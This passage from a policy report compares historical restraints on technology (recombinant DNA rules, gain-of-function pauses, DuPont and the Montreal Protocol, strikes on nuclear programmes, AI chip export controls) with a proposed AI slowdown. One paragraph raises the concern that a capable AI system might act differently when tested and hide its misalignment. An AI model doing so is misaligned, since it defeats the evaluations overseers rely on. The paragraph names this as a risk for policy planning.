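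The National Academy of Sciences' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) recommended that most experiments go ahead, with containment that matched the estimated risk. Physical containment keeps organisms inside the laboratory, with measures ranging from careful technique to airlocks. Biological containment relies on weakened bacteria that can hardly survive outside it. The participants also wanted scientists to keep deferring a few experiments that seemed unsafe even with the precautions then available.

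The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biomedical research, turned this into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment, and scientists could use less of one if they used more of the other. Someone cloning random fragments of monkey DNA could work in a maximum-security laboratory with weakened bacteria, or at the next level down with bacteria that had also passed tests in animals. Bacteria counted as weakened only if fewer than one in 100 million could maintain the foreign DNA outside the laboratory.

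NIH had no general power to regulate biology, so it enforced its guidelines through its grants. NIH (2026) describes the current guidelines as "a term and condition of award" for the institutions it supports. A university that ignored them could lose funding for its other research too, which gave administrators a reason to watch their scientists. Even so, in 1977 a team in San Francisco cloned the rat insulin gene using a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. The scientists destroyed the clones and started again, but the public learned of the incident only months later, from a journalist.

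### Why companies went along

The grant conditions did not apply to companies that took no NIH money. Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies, opened in 1976. The next year, members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have created a national commission to regulate all such work, whoever paid for it. Universities and scientific societies, including the American Society for Microbiology, lobbied hard against the stricter proposals, and new evidence made the research look less dangerous. Kennedy dropped his bill that autumn, and none of the bills passed.

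Companies generally followed the guidelines anyway, and in 1980 NIH set up a voluntary scheme in which they could submit their plans without giving away trade secrets. They had reasons to cooperate, since they recruited from universities where the rules were normal practice, they feared lawsuits, and some cities were passing rules of their own. Congress might also have returned to the subject if a company had behaved badly. So the companies' good behaviour is only weak evidence that an industry will restrain itself when nobody is threatening to regulate it.

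Complying with the rules was also a fairly small burden. In the race to make human insulin in bacteria, a Harvard team had to take its experiment to a maximum-security military laboratory in England in 1978 because it was using a natural human gene. Contamination ruined the attempt. Genentech and its partners built their gene from chemicals, which avoided the strictest containment requirements, and succeeded that August. The rules influenced who won and how, but they did not delay the product for long.

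### How the rules came down

In June 1977, specialists on gut bacteria met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that scientists were very unlikely to turn the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* into an epidemic germ by accident. The strain had spent decades in laboratories and no longer colonised the gut well. NIH scientists then tested one of the feared experiments. They put the DNA of a mouse virus into *E. coli*, gave the bacteria to mice, and found that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus.

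NIH lowered most of the containment requirements at the end of 1978 and exempted many experiments. After further revisions, most work needed only ordinary precautions by the early 1980s. The graded system made this much easier because NIH could move one type of experiment down one level when the evidence justified it, whereas a regulator with only a ban must either keep it or abandon it. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing the guidelines with a policy that covers all biohazards but removes red tape for low-risk research.

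A company proposing a slowdown in AI could copy this design, with strict limits at first and a published list of the test results that would allow them to be relaxed. But the tests might be harder to trust. A capable AI system, unlike a laboratory strain of bacteria, might behave differently because it is being tested. This is the problem Kokotajlo raised about systems that hide their misalignment.

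### What critics said about Asilomar

James Watson, who had signed Berg's letter, soon decided that the alarm had been a mistake. The early fears were indeed much too strong, and some scientists spent years working under restrictions they turned out not to need. But the letter's signers could not have known this in 1974, and the pause itself delayed the field by only months, in a history that now spans half a century. The overly strict rules that followed did more harm, which NIH might have reduced by running the mouse experiments sooner.

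Critics also complain that a small group of experts decided a public question among themselves. The organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. The encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* notes that the meeting's broader implications remain controversial. Defenders reply that the participants could agree in a few days only because the agenda was so narrow. The public got a say later. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A board of residents with no special expertise studied the subject for months and voted to let the work resume with extra precautions. NIH added more outsiders to its advisory committee in 1978.

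Leaving out misuse was more serious. Airlocks and weakened bacteria protect against accidents, but they don't stop someone who wants to cause harm. Soviet weapons scientists were already interested in genetic engineering. An AI slowdown that only gave developers time to prevent accidents would also fail to protect against misuse.

### Making viruses more dangerous

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The controversial kind makes a virus deadlier or more contagious to help researchers prepare vaccines or learn which natural mutations to watch for. In 2012 two groups made headlines by giving the H5N1 bird flu virus the ability to spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Akst recounts in *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* that flu researchers then observed a year-long moratorium.

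The government's own pause came on 17 October 2014, after a series of safety lapses in federal laboratories, including a possible exposure of staff to live anthrax. It surprised many researchers, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*. Agencies would release no new money for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious in mammals, according to the government's published answers to common questions (U.S. Government, 2014). (SARS and MERS are severe coronavirus diseases.) Agencies stopped the work they had under contract, but they could only ask scientists with existing grants to pause voluntarily. So a government may have trouble stopping research partway through, even when it funds the work.

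NIH first identified 18 projects that the pause might cover, and the count later rose to 21, as Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reported. Ten eventually received permission to continue, leaving eight influenza and three MERS projects on hold, according to Science Trends' *U.S. Has Lifted A 3-Year Long Ban On Creating Deadly Viruses*. On paper, the test for an exception was demanding. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes that an agency head had to find the work "urgently necessary".

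Officials expected a review to take 12 months, but the pause lasted 38. It ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted a review framework, according to NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects*. Under the framework, a department-level committee would examine proposals likely to create enhanced pandemic germs and consider, among other things, whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method existed. An HHS page on the framework shows only three projects that had gone through it.

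The number was small partly because the funding agency decided what to send to the committee. NIH judged that the bat coronavirus experiments it funded at the Wuhan Institute of Virology fell outside the definition, so it did not refer the grant. In 2021 NIH told Congress that some mice given a modified virus in that work had become sicker than those given the original, and that the grantee had not reported this promptly. The viruses were too distantly related to SARS-CoV-2 to have caused the pandemic, but the episode badly damaged trust in a system that let a funder decide whether its own projects were dangerous.

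Evidence has done much less to settle this dispute than it did for recombinant DNA. In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of such work in one laboratory had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the ferret experiments, argued that a laboratory infection would spread to others less than once in 33 billion years. No experiment like feeding bacteria to mice can show who is right, because the danger lies in a rare human error. The rules have therefore tended to change after accidents and elections. Estimates of the risk from advanced AI differ widely for similar reasons, and a government that waits for the experts to agree may not act until something goes wrong.

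### From the 2025 order to late 2026

The Biden administration wrote a broader policy that was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and universities had prepared for it. On 5 May, President Donald Trump signed an order to replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), told agencies to suspend dangerous gain-of-function work and produce a new policy within 120 days. Violators could lose federal life-science grants for up to five years.

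Agencies stopped projects quickly but missed the deadline for the policy, Reason (2025) reported that September. A year later, about 40 projects were still on hold, roughly half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's Chinese news feature on the dispute, *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Tuberculosis is an odd main target for a rule about pandemics because it spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it.

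The new policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), finally appeared in July 2026. It bans federal funding for work on any biological agent if the work is likely to have one of seven outcomes, such as making the agent spread more easily or resist treatment, and could seriously harm society. It also bans funding for "mirror" organisms, which are built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. A single independent body must first review any project that might have one of the seven outcomes, so funders can no longer decide alone. That body may audit up to a quarter of the proposals that applicants say fall outside the rules.

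Lipsitch called the 2014 pause "really excellent news", but he said in 2026 that the new policy could be both too lax and too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thinks the policy is meant to frighten people away from all infectious disease research. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the ban would weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

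NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the suspended projects on hold until agencies issue detailed guidance and the review body exists. The guidance was due in mid-November 2026, and universities have until January 2027 to set up their own review committees. The "temporary" suspension has already lasted well over a year. Scientists deciding whether to support a pause in their own field will notice that, and a company asking for an AI slowdown should expect its staff and investors to worry that it could also drag on.

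### The six questions

| Question | Recombinant DNA, from 1974 | Dangerous virus research, from 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked for restraint? | Leading scientists in the field | Critics among scientists, then the White House |
| Did the government think it was ahead? | Yes, though it had no single rival in mind | Yes, and it wanted to keep its lead in biotechnology |
| What did it think the technology was worth? | A great deal, and most of it could continue | Some value for vaccines and surveillance, but experts disagreed |
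| Could compliance be checked? | Mostly through publications and colleagues | Through grant paperwork and, since 2026, audits |
| Who bore the cost? | Researchers, through delays | A few dozen laboratories, and possibly patients |
| What happened afterwards? | NIH relaxed the rules and an industry grew | The pause ended after three years, and a ban followed in 2026 |

The recombinant DNA pause is the more encouraging case, because the government valued the technology and still accepted limits on it. But nobody asked the government to let a military rival get ahead. Berg's co-signers also mostly ran their own laboratories, so they could impose the limits on themselves, while the AI company employees who wrote to the US government in July 2026 can't stop their employers' training runs.

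### When developers have their own money

Even in biology, funding conditions have never covered all research. The July 2026 policy acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States would need a new law. Trump's order had called for a strategy on privately funded work, including any necessary legislative proposal, by November 2025. More than eight months after that date, the policy said only that a working group would explore the options. Grant conditions also don't bind foreign laboratories that take no American money. In the 1970s other countries largely followed with rules of their own, but they had little military reason to refuse.

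A leading AI company raises its own capital, so threatening its research grants would achieve almost nothing. The government could instead put conditions on what it buys. Trump's order covers contracts as well as grants, and the July policy makes universities that take federal life-science money report risky research that others pay for. A federal contract could require an AI company to accept limits on all its training, including for models it never sells to the government. This would work only if the company needed the contract more than the freedom to train without limits, and careless companies would probably be the first to give up the contract.

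The order's plan for private laboratories also relied on suppliers. Many biologists order custom DNA from manufacturers, so a requirement to screen those orders can reach even a laboratory that has never applied for a grant. Computer chips offer a similar point of control in AI, and an AI developer would find it even harder to make its own chips than a biologist would to make DNA. Screening works best when dangerous orders look different from ordinary ones. Dangerous DNA sequences often do, but a company can use the same chips for a risky training run as it uses to serve its customers.

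That leaves legislation, or a believable threat of it. In 1977 the bills in Congress helped make voluntary rules attractive to biotechnology companies, for whom compliance was a small burden. An AI company that slowed down could lose its market lead, so getting the same cooperation would take a much more serious threat. A leading company that wants a slowdown therefore has reason to support a law that binds its competitors, even if it would rather keep its own commitments voluntary.

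## DuPont and the limits on ozone-destroying chemicals, 1974 to 1988

In September 1986 the American company DuPont, the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), asked governments to limit them worldwide. A year later the Montreal Protocol set such limits. DuPont's case is the closest older parallel to a leading AI company working with its government on a slowdown. DuPont understood the product better than most officials did, made money from it, and stood to lose sales to foreign rivals if only American companies had to cut back.

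Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, nonflammable, noncorrosive and nontoxic. Companies used them to cool refrigerators, propel aerosol sprays, blow foam and clean electronics. They are so stable that they drift up to the stratosphere intact, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine converts ozone to ordinary oxygen without being used up, so one chlorine atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer and cataracts. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published the theory that CFCs destroy ozone in the stratosphere in 1974, before anyone had measured a loss.

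### A promise and a decade of resistance

DuPont promised in newspaper advertisements and before Congress to stop making CFCs if "reputable evidence" showed that they harmed health by depleting ozone (Smith 1998, *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy*). But the company set no threshold and would judge the evidence itself. An AI company's promise to stop at some dangerous capability has the same weakness unless an outsider decides when the company has reached that capability.

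Meanwhile DuPont asked Congress to wait two or three years for more research. It warned that CFCs supported $8 billion of business a year and 200,000 American jobs (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997, *There's Money in the Air*). In 1975 Johnson Wax, a DuPont customer, announced that it would remove CFCs from its sprays, and other consumer brands followed. The US government banned most aerosol uses in 1978.

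The main European producers kept selling CFCs for aerosols. Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that DuPont and other US manufacturers lost 20% of the global market because of the American ban. The ban also left them with idle factories, which kept prices low for more than a decade. DuPont had learned that a leading company could lose business when its government acted alone.

In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed extending the limits to other uses. To oppose this, DuPont helped set up the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby group of producers and users. DuPont also argued that any further controls should be international, which was mostly a way of resisting them, since no treaty was likely soon. Then new scientific reports lowered the predicted ozone loss from about 16% to between 2% and 4%, and the Reagan administration was reluctant to regulate. DuPont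 stopped funding its research on substitutes.

### The change of position in 1986

In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen about 40% below its level in the 1960s. No model had predicted this "ozone hole", and scientists disagreed about its cause. CFC production was also growing again. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, modelled continued growth and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. They concluded that production should not rise further, and senior managers agreed. Steed also believed that the United States would impose strict rules unless the industry acted first.

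The Alliance dropped its opposition to controls on 16 September. Soon afterwards, DuPont announced that it supported a United Nations agreement to limit emissions worldwide, though it still saw no immediate danger at current levels. It said that companies could introduce alternatives in volume within about five years if they had the "necessary incentives", which in effect meant that governments would have to create a market for them.

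DuPont could afford to make this offer. In 1985 it had half of the American CFC market and 27% of the world market, but its CFC sales of about $600 million a year were only 2% of its total sales. According to Smith, the CFC business's after-tax operating profit was about 3% of its sales in the early 1980s. At that rate, sales of $600 million would produce a profit of about $18 million.

The substitutes were promising but far from ready. Dialogue Earth notes that DuPont identified the leading candidate, HFC-134a, in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. HFC-134a contains no chlorine, so it doesn't destroy ozone as CFCs do. DuPont expected its substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the most common CFCs, and nobody would pay that while CFCs were still available. In March 1988, the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that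 HFC-134a still faced at least five years of safety tests. DuPont had recently discovered that another promising substitute, a solvent for electronics, was highly toxic to laboratory animals.

### Why a leader can gain from binding its rivals

How widely a limit applies matters a lot to a company with thin profits, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the company sells 100 units at $1.00 each, and each costs $0.97 to make, so its profit is $3.

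- If only its own country halves production, foreign competition may keep the price at $1.00. The company sells 50 units and makes $1.50.
- If every country halves production, CFCs become scarce. If the price rises to $1.10, the company makes 13 cents on each of 50 units, or $6.50.

The example ignores the cost of idle factories, but it shows how a worldwide limit can raise profits even as sales fall. DuPont also stood to gain from selling substitutes. Making them required advanced engineering and hundreds of millions of dollars, and DuPont was well placed to be one of the few large companies that could compete. Maxwell and Briscoe call the resulting alliance between DuPont and environmentalists a coalition of "the green and the greedy". Critics suspect that AI companies that ask for regulation have similar motives.

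### Why the US government led the talks

American law made it hard for the government to do nothing. Since 1977 the Clean Air Act had required the EPA to regulate any substance that it could reasonably expect to damage the ozone layer and endanger health, without waiting for proof. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the EPA, and the settlement required the agency to propose a decision on further CFC rules by May 1987 and make it final by November. Bills in Congress would have cut American CFC use by up to 95%, whatever other countries did.

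American companies therefore had to choose between a treaty and strict rules that applied only to them. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, called American-only controls "the worst possible outcome for U.S. industry and consumers" in a State Department briefing, *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (1987).

The cabinet split even though industry backed a limit. The Interior Department, under Donald Hodel, argued that Europe and Japan should first ban CFCs in aerosols, as the United States had. The State Department replied in *Ozone Negotiations Letter to Attorney General Meese* (Negroponte, 1987) that the United States had proposed this four years earlier, and that other countries had rejected it because Americans still used more CFCs per person than Europeans, even without aerosols. It added that most of the long-lived CFCs already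 released had come from American production.

President Ronald Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers then found that a freeze followed by a 20% cut would prevent about 990,000 American deaths, and that the benefits would be roughly 100 times the costs. It thought a further 30% cut was justified. The council had started out sceptical of regulation, so opponents could not easily dismiss its findings as environmental advocacy. In June 1987 Reagan approved every option that the State Department and the EPA supported, according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024). Lee Thomas, who ran the EPA, later told TIME that Reagan was especially supportive once it became clear that business backed the treaty and that alternatives would have a market.

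### How the Montreal Protocol worked

About two dozen countries signed the protocol on 16 September 1987. It largely followed the instructions that the White House (1987) had given its negotiators.

- **Scheduled cuts.** Members would freeze their use of the main CFCs at 1986 levels from mid-1989, cut it by 20% by mid-1994 and reach a 50% cut by mid-1999. The last cut would happen automatically unless a large majority voted to stop it.
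- **Trade measures.** Members would restrict trade in CFCs, and later in some products containing them, with countries that stayed out.
- **Scientific reviews.** Expert panels would regularly reassess the science and the available technology, so that members could change the schedule or add chemicals.
- **Extra time.** Developing countries that used little could delay their cuts for ten years and increase their use in the meantime.

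The trade measures made it harder to profit by staying out of the treaty. The United States, Japan and the European Community accounted for about 90% of production and consumption, so a country outside the treaty would lose access to most of the market. The measures also partly made up for weak verification. The US Department of State's *Domestic Policy Council Proposed Guidance for Ozone Protocol Negotiations* described on-site inspections as costly and probably ineffective. Governments relied mainly on production and trade figures, which were easier to collect because few companies made CFCs.

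Trade penalties and extra time did not persuade India and China, which joined only after richer countries agreed in 1990 to help pay for the change. An Indian diplomat had earlier told Benedick that this was a "rich man's problem" that needed a rich man's solution.

The automatic schedule of cuts may be the part of the Montreal Protocol's design that is most useful for a slowdown in AI. Governments often put off a difficult limit by promising to consider it later. Under the protocol, anyone who wanted a weaker limit would have to win a new vote, and companies could start investing at once on the assumption that the cuts would happen.

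### DuPont leaves the business

In February 1988 three senators reminded DuPont of its promise from the 1970s and asked it to stop making CFCs. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, refused, saying the evidence did not point to a need for dramatic cuts. In March the Ozone Trends Panel, an international scientific group, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by between 1.7% and 3%. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry.

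The next week, three weeks after Heckert's refusal, DuPont announced that it would phase out the most damaging CFCs completely. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* called this a "dramatic reversal". The company gave no date at first and later aimed for the end of the century. It was still making CFCs in 1995, when it said that the US government had asked it to continue. So DuPont took 13 years to accept that the condition in its promise had been met, and several more to fully carry out the promise.

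### Science, profit or diplomacy

DuPont said that it had followed the science, and Glas, the head of its CFC division, explained the phase-out that way in *Du Pont's position on CFCs*. That explanation is more convincing for March 1988 than for September 1986. In 1988 the company changed its mind within days of strong new evidence, before its main substitute had passed its tests. In 1986 it had no such evidence and still thought the uncertainties were large. Most scientists then regarded the ozone hole as an anomaly that might have natural causes, but the hole alarmed the public and made regulation much more likely.

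Maxwell and Briscoe put more weight on profit. They argue that DuPont had already decided in 1986 that its future lay with substitutes, and that the new evidence of 1988 only sped up the change. The low profits on CFCs and the expected price of substitutes support this argument. DuPont's research spending fits it less well. Smith found that until 1988 the company spent less than half its average share of sales on research in this area, which is surprising if it already planned to capture the market for substitutes. In his history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Edward Parson also rejects the popular story that a secret breakthrough in substitutes led to the change.

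Europe's chemical companies are an even better test. Maxwell and Briscoe say these companies had the same long-term interests as DuPont, yet resisted deep cuts almost until the treaty was signed. They faced much weaker pressure at home. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005), Benedick recalls finding an official European negotiating instruction on the letterhead of Atochem, a French producer. Substitutes made a limit affordable for both the European and American companies, but only the American ones expected strict rules even without a treaty.

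Benedick credits scientists and diplomats with bringing reluctant governments together. He had an obvious interest in that account, but American pressure did help move Europe and Japan. Without it, DuPont's support might have produced only a cap on growth, since the company preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years. Most plausibly, the science made American regulation likely, the threat of regulation gave DuPont a reason to want a treaty, and the substitutes let it accept one without losing much. Diplomats then won deeper cuts than the company had requested.

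DuPont did not control what followed. A company that asks for regulation may get more of it than it wanted, as DuPont did in 1990, when Congress taxed the extra profits from scarce CFCs and limited some of the substitutes. Electronics companies switched to washing circuit boards with water-based solutions, or stopped washing them, and no longer needed the replacement DuPont had planned to sell them.

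### The six questions

The aerosol ban and the treaty covered the same chemicals, but only the treaty bound foreign producers.

| Question | American aerosol ban, 1978 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked for restraint? | Scientists, consumers and environmental groups | The EPA, environmental groups and, from 1986, the industry |
| Did the government think it was ahead? | American companies led the market, but this was not a strategic race | They still led, but had lost ground since 1978 |
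| What did it think the technology was worth? | Little in sprays, which had alternatives | A lot in refrigeration, until substitutes arrived |
| Could compliance be checked? | Yes, at home | Mostly, through production and trade figures |
| Who bore the cost? | American producers | Producers and users in all member countries |
| What happened afterwards? | European producers gained market share | Members moved to a full phase-out |

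The treaty has since halted 99% of the world's production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018). Its success is little evidence that a government would give up a military advantage, because CFCs offered little or none.

### What could replace frontier AI

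*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists alternative technologies among the conditions that made the Montreal Protocol work, along with scientific consensus and help for countries that would bear the costs. It adds that AI moves faster and affects competition more immediately. AI also lacks an obvious substitute. Chemists could make a refrigerant without chlorine that still cooled food, but the capabilities that make an AI system dangerous, such as doing research without supervision, are often the ones customers and governments want.

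One possible substitute for more powerful AI is the AI that already exists. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), which proposes banning the largest training runs outside a single international body, cites the switch from CFCs to HFCs as a precedent and says most current AI development could continue. Companies could compete to build better products from permitted models. They might earn more from each model, because rivals would take longer to make it obsolete. But existing AI cannot do everything the banned systems would do, and a government that wanted those abilities for its army would not accept it as a replacement.

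Safer frontier models would resemble HFC-134a more closely. A company that found a reliable but expensive way to control powerful AI would benefit from a law requiring its rivals to meet the same standard. Like DuPont, it could support the law out of both conviction and self-interest. But DuPont knew which chemicals to test and roughly how long the tests would take, while no AI company can predict as confidently when it will know how to control a superintelligence. A replacement can also bring new dangers. HFC-134a spares the ozone layer but is a powerful greenhouse gas, and in 2016 governments agreed to phase down HFCs too.

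The leading AI companies also have more to lose than DuPont did. CFCs were 2% of DuPont's sales, whereas frontier models are the core business of OpenAI and Anthropic. Google is closer to DuPont's position because it has a large income from advertising.

But a government might not have to wait for a finished substitute. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) reports that DuPont increased its spending on CFC alternatives to more than $30 million in 1988 and $45 million in 1989, after the treaty had made a market for them likely. A law might likewise make safety research more profitable by setting a date after which no company could train a more capable model without meeting a demanding safety standard. If nobody met the standard in time, the government would have to decide whether to enforce the pause in training.

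## Acting against a rival's programme, from nuclear sites to AI chips

While American negotiators were finishing the test ban treaty in 1963, President Kennedy was looking for a way to stop China from testing a nuclear bomb. Governments have used air strikes, sabotage and trade bans against other countries' dangerous technology, often while developing the same technology themselves. In every case here the target was an enemy or a rival, so these cases are better evidence of how a government would treat a hostile AI developer than a reckless one.

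### China's first bomb, 1963 to 1964

One adviser recalled that Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test might be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, used declassified documents to show that officials in Kennedy's administration drew up contingency plans for air attacks on Chinese nuclear plants and discussed commando raids with Taiwan's government. They also approached Khrushchev about joint action, but he refused.

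Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, did the most to weaken the case for force. In an October 1963 study he argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia. China's leaders would probably stay cautious, because American forces could strike China and it could not strike back at the United States. In April 1964 he compared four ways to attack: American bombers, Taiwanese bombers, agents already inside China, and a 100-man sabotage team from Taiwan. He accepted that destroying the plants would remove India's immediate reason to build a bomb. But he thought an attack would delay China's programme by perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably rebuild underground with stronger air defences. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases, and the United States might not have found all the sites.

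His doubts about the intelligence were justified. American analysts expected a plutonium bomb and thought China had a plutonium reactor at Baotou. The reactor project was at another site, and the first Chinese bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou. Johnson himself, relying on faulty data, had called the Lanzhou plant "incomplete and possibly incompleteable" months after it began producing the uranium the bomb needed. In late August the CIA predicted that China would not test a bomb before the end of the year, but China did so on 16 October.

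The United States had decided a month earlier not to attack. On 15 September President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers agreed that a Chinese test would be better than "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action", and Johnson approved. He also faced an election in seven weeks, running as the candidate of peace. The advisers kept the option of bombing the plants if a war broke out for other reasons, and the government approached Moscow again. The Soviet ambassador replied that Chinese nuclear weapons had no importance against either superpower. Afterwards Johnson's government used trade controls to keep advanced products away from the Chinese programme.

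Burr and Richelson think an attack would have done far more harm than good. The episode also shows that a government's willingness to use force depends heavily on what it thinks the technology will do. American officials could tolerate a Chinese bomb because they had a much larger arsenal to deter its use. A government that expected a rival's superintelligence to neutralise its own weapons could not rely on deterrence in this way.

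### Iraq and Syria

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad that was not yet operating. Supporters of preventive strikes often treat this as their best example. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, doubts that the strike delayed an Iraqi bomb by much, partly because the reactor was poorly equipped to make plutonium.

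Later Iraqi sources support a more complicated account. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* concludes that Israel's attack on the reactor forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route, but also triggered a secret nuclear weapons programme where none had existed. Iraq became more determined, and ten years later, despite gross inefficiency, it was on the threshold of a nuclear weapon.

The secret programme was also much harder to bomb. According to the US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), American planners had two nuclear targets on their list when the 1991 war with Iraq began. Inspectors later found more than twenty sites. Iraq had to let the inspectors in after losing the war, and they ended the programme more thoroughly than the bombing had.

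Syria is a better example for supporters of force. In September 2007 Israel destroyed a nearly finished reactor at al-Kibar, in the Syrian desert. Chellaney (2025), in *Israel's preemptive war could finally push Iran to go nuclear*, writes that this delayed Syria's nuclear ambitions without eliminating them. However, there is no public evidence that Syria built a second reactor, and a civil war began there in 2011. Israel did not admit to the strike for more than ten years, which made it easier for the Syrian government not to respond.

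### Sabotage and air strikes in Iran

Sabotage can be easier to deny than an air raid. Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, attacked Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant used centrifuges, which spin uranium gas very fast to concentrate the form that bombs need. Stuxnet changed the centrifuges' speed until some broke, while it played back normal readings to the operators.

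Security researchers discovered the worm in 2010. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that the worm may have destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges. American officials told the *New York Times* that the wider sabotage campaign had set Iran back 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka was much more sceptical in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), because Iran's enrichment capacity kept growing during the attack. Either way, the operation did not start a war, which is a large advantage over bombing.

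In June 2025 Israel bombed nuclear sites in Iran and killed several of Iran's nuclear scientists. The United States then bombed three sites, including Fordow, an enrichment plant under a mountain. An early American intelligence assessment, which leaked within days, estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by a few months, but the Pentagon later put the delay at up to two years. Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade. Nobody can estimate the delay well without knowing where that uranium is.

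*Why Israel should be wary of a strike on Iran's nuclear programme* (Messmer, 2024) used Osirak as a warning about miscalculation before the 2025 strikes on Iran. A few days into the campaign, Chellaney warned that the attack could make an Iranian bomb inevitable. But bombing can also set a programme back by killing people and destroying equipment that a country struggles to replace. The 2025 strikes did not settle the dispute, and by 2026 the United States and Iran were in a wider war.

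The policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* also warns that strikes may halt a programme for a while but can drive it underground and give the attacker a false sense of security. Those effects would undermine an AI slowdown, which needs a clear view of what the other side is doing.

### When governments have used force

Fuhrmann points out in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that attacks on nuclear plants are rare. Four conditions help explain why Israel bombed Osirak while the United States did not attack China's nuclear programme.

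- **Few and known sites.** Israel had one reactor to destroy in Iraq. American planners were unsure how many Chinese plants they needed to hit or what the plants made.
- **A weak risk of retaliation.** In 1981 Iraq was already fighting a war with Iran. China could have attacked Taiwan, and none of the countries that suffered these attacks had nuclear weapons.
- **A clear threat.** Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps found in 2010 that governments were likelier to attack or consider attacking a nuclear programme if they had fought its owner before, if the owner was highly autocratic, and if the two countries' interests diverged.
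- **No cheaper choice.** Israel had failed to persuade France to stop supplying Iraq. President Johnson could fall back on nuclear deterrence and trade controls.

If an American president wanted to stop a Chinese AI project, perhaps one of these conditions would hold, since the largest data centres are few and easy to see from space. But China can retaliate with nuclear weapons, and experts disagree about how dangerous its AI would be. The president could also restrict chip exports, a much less drastic option than bombing, because Chinese developers have depended heavily on chips that American companies design.

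### The chip rules of October 2022

On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, used that dependence. It required licences to send advanced AI chips, and much of the equipment for making them, to China, and said it would normally refuse applications. BIS explained that China was using such technology to build advanced weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. It did not cite the risk of AI escaping human control.

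The rule covered a chip only if both its computing performance and the speed of its connection to other chips passed certain limits. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, slowed the connection and legally sold the modified chips to China. A year later BIS changed the test so that a slower connection no longer exempted a powerful chip. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* describes the aim as limiting access to chips "critical for military advantage". In December 2024 BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* tightened the rules on chipmaking and advanced computing again.

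These controls came closest to a safety policy in January 2025, when the Biden administration issued a new rule in its last week. The rule was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors, and under it foreign buyers could get chips and models if they accepted certain safety and security measures, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. It also covered model weights. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and told officials not to enforce it, the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

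### From bans to sales and back

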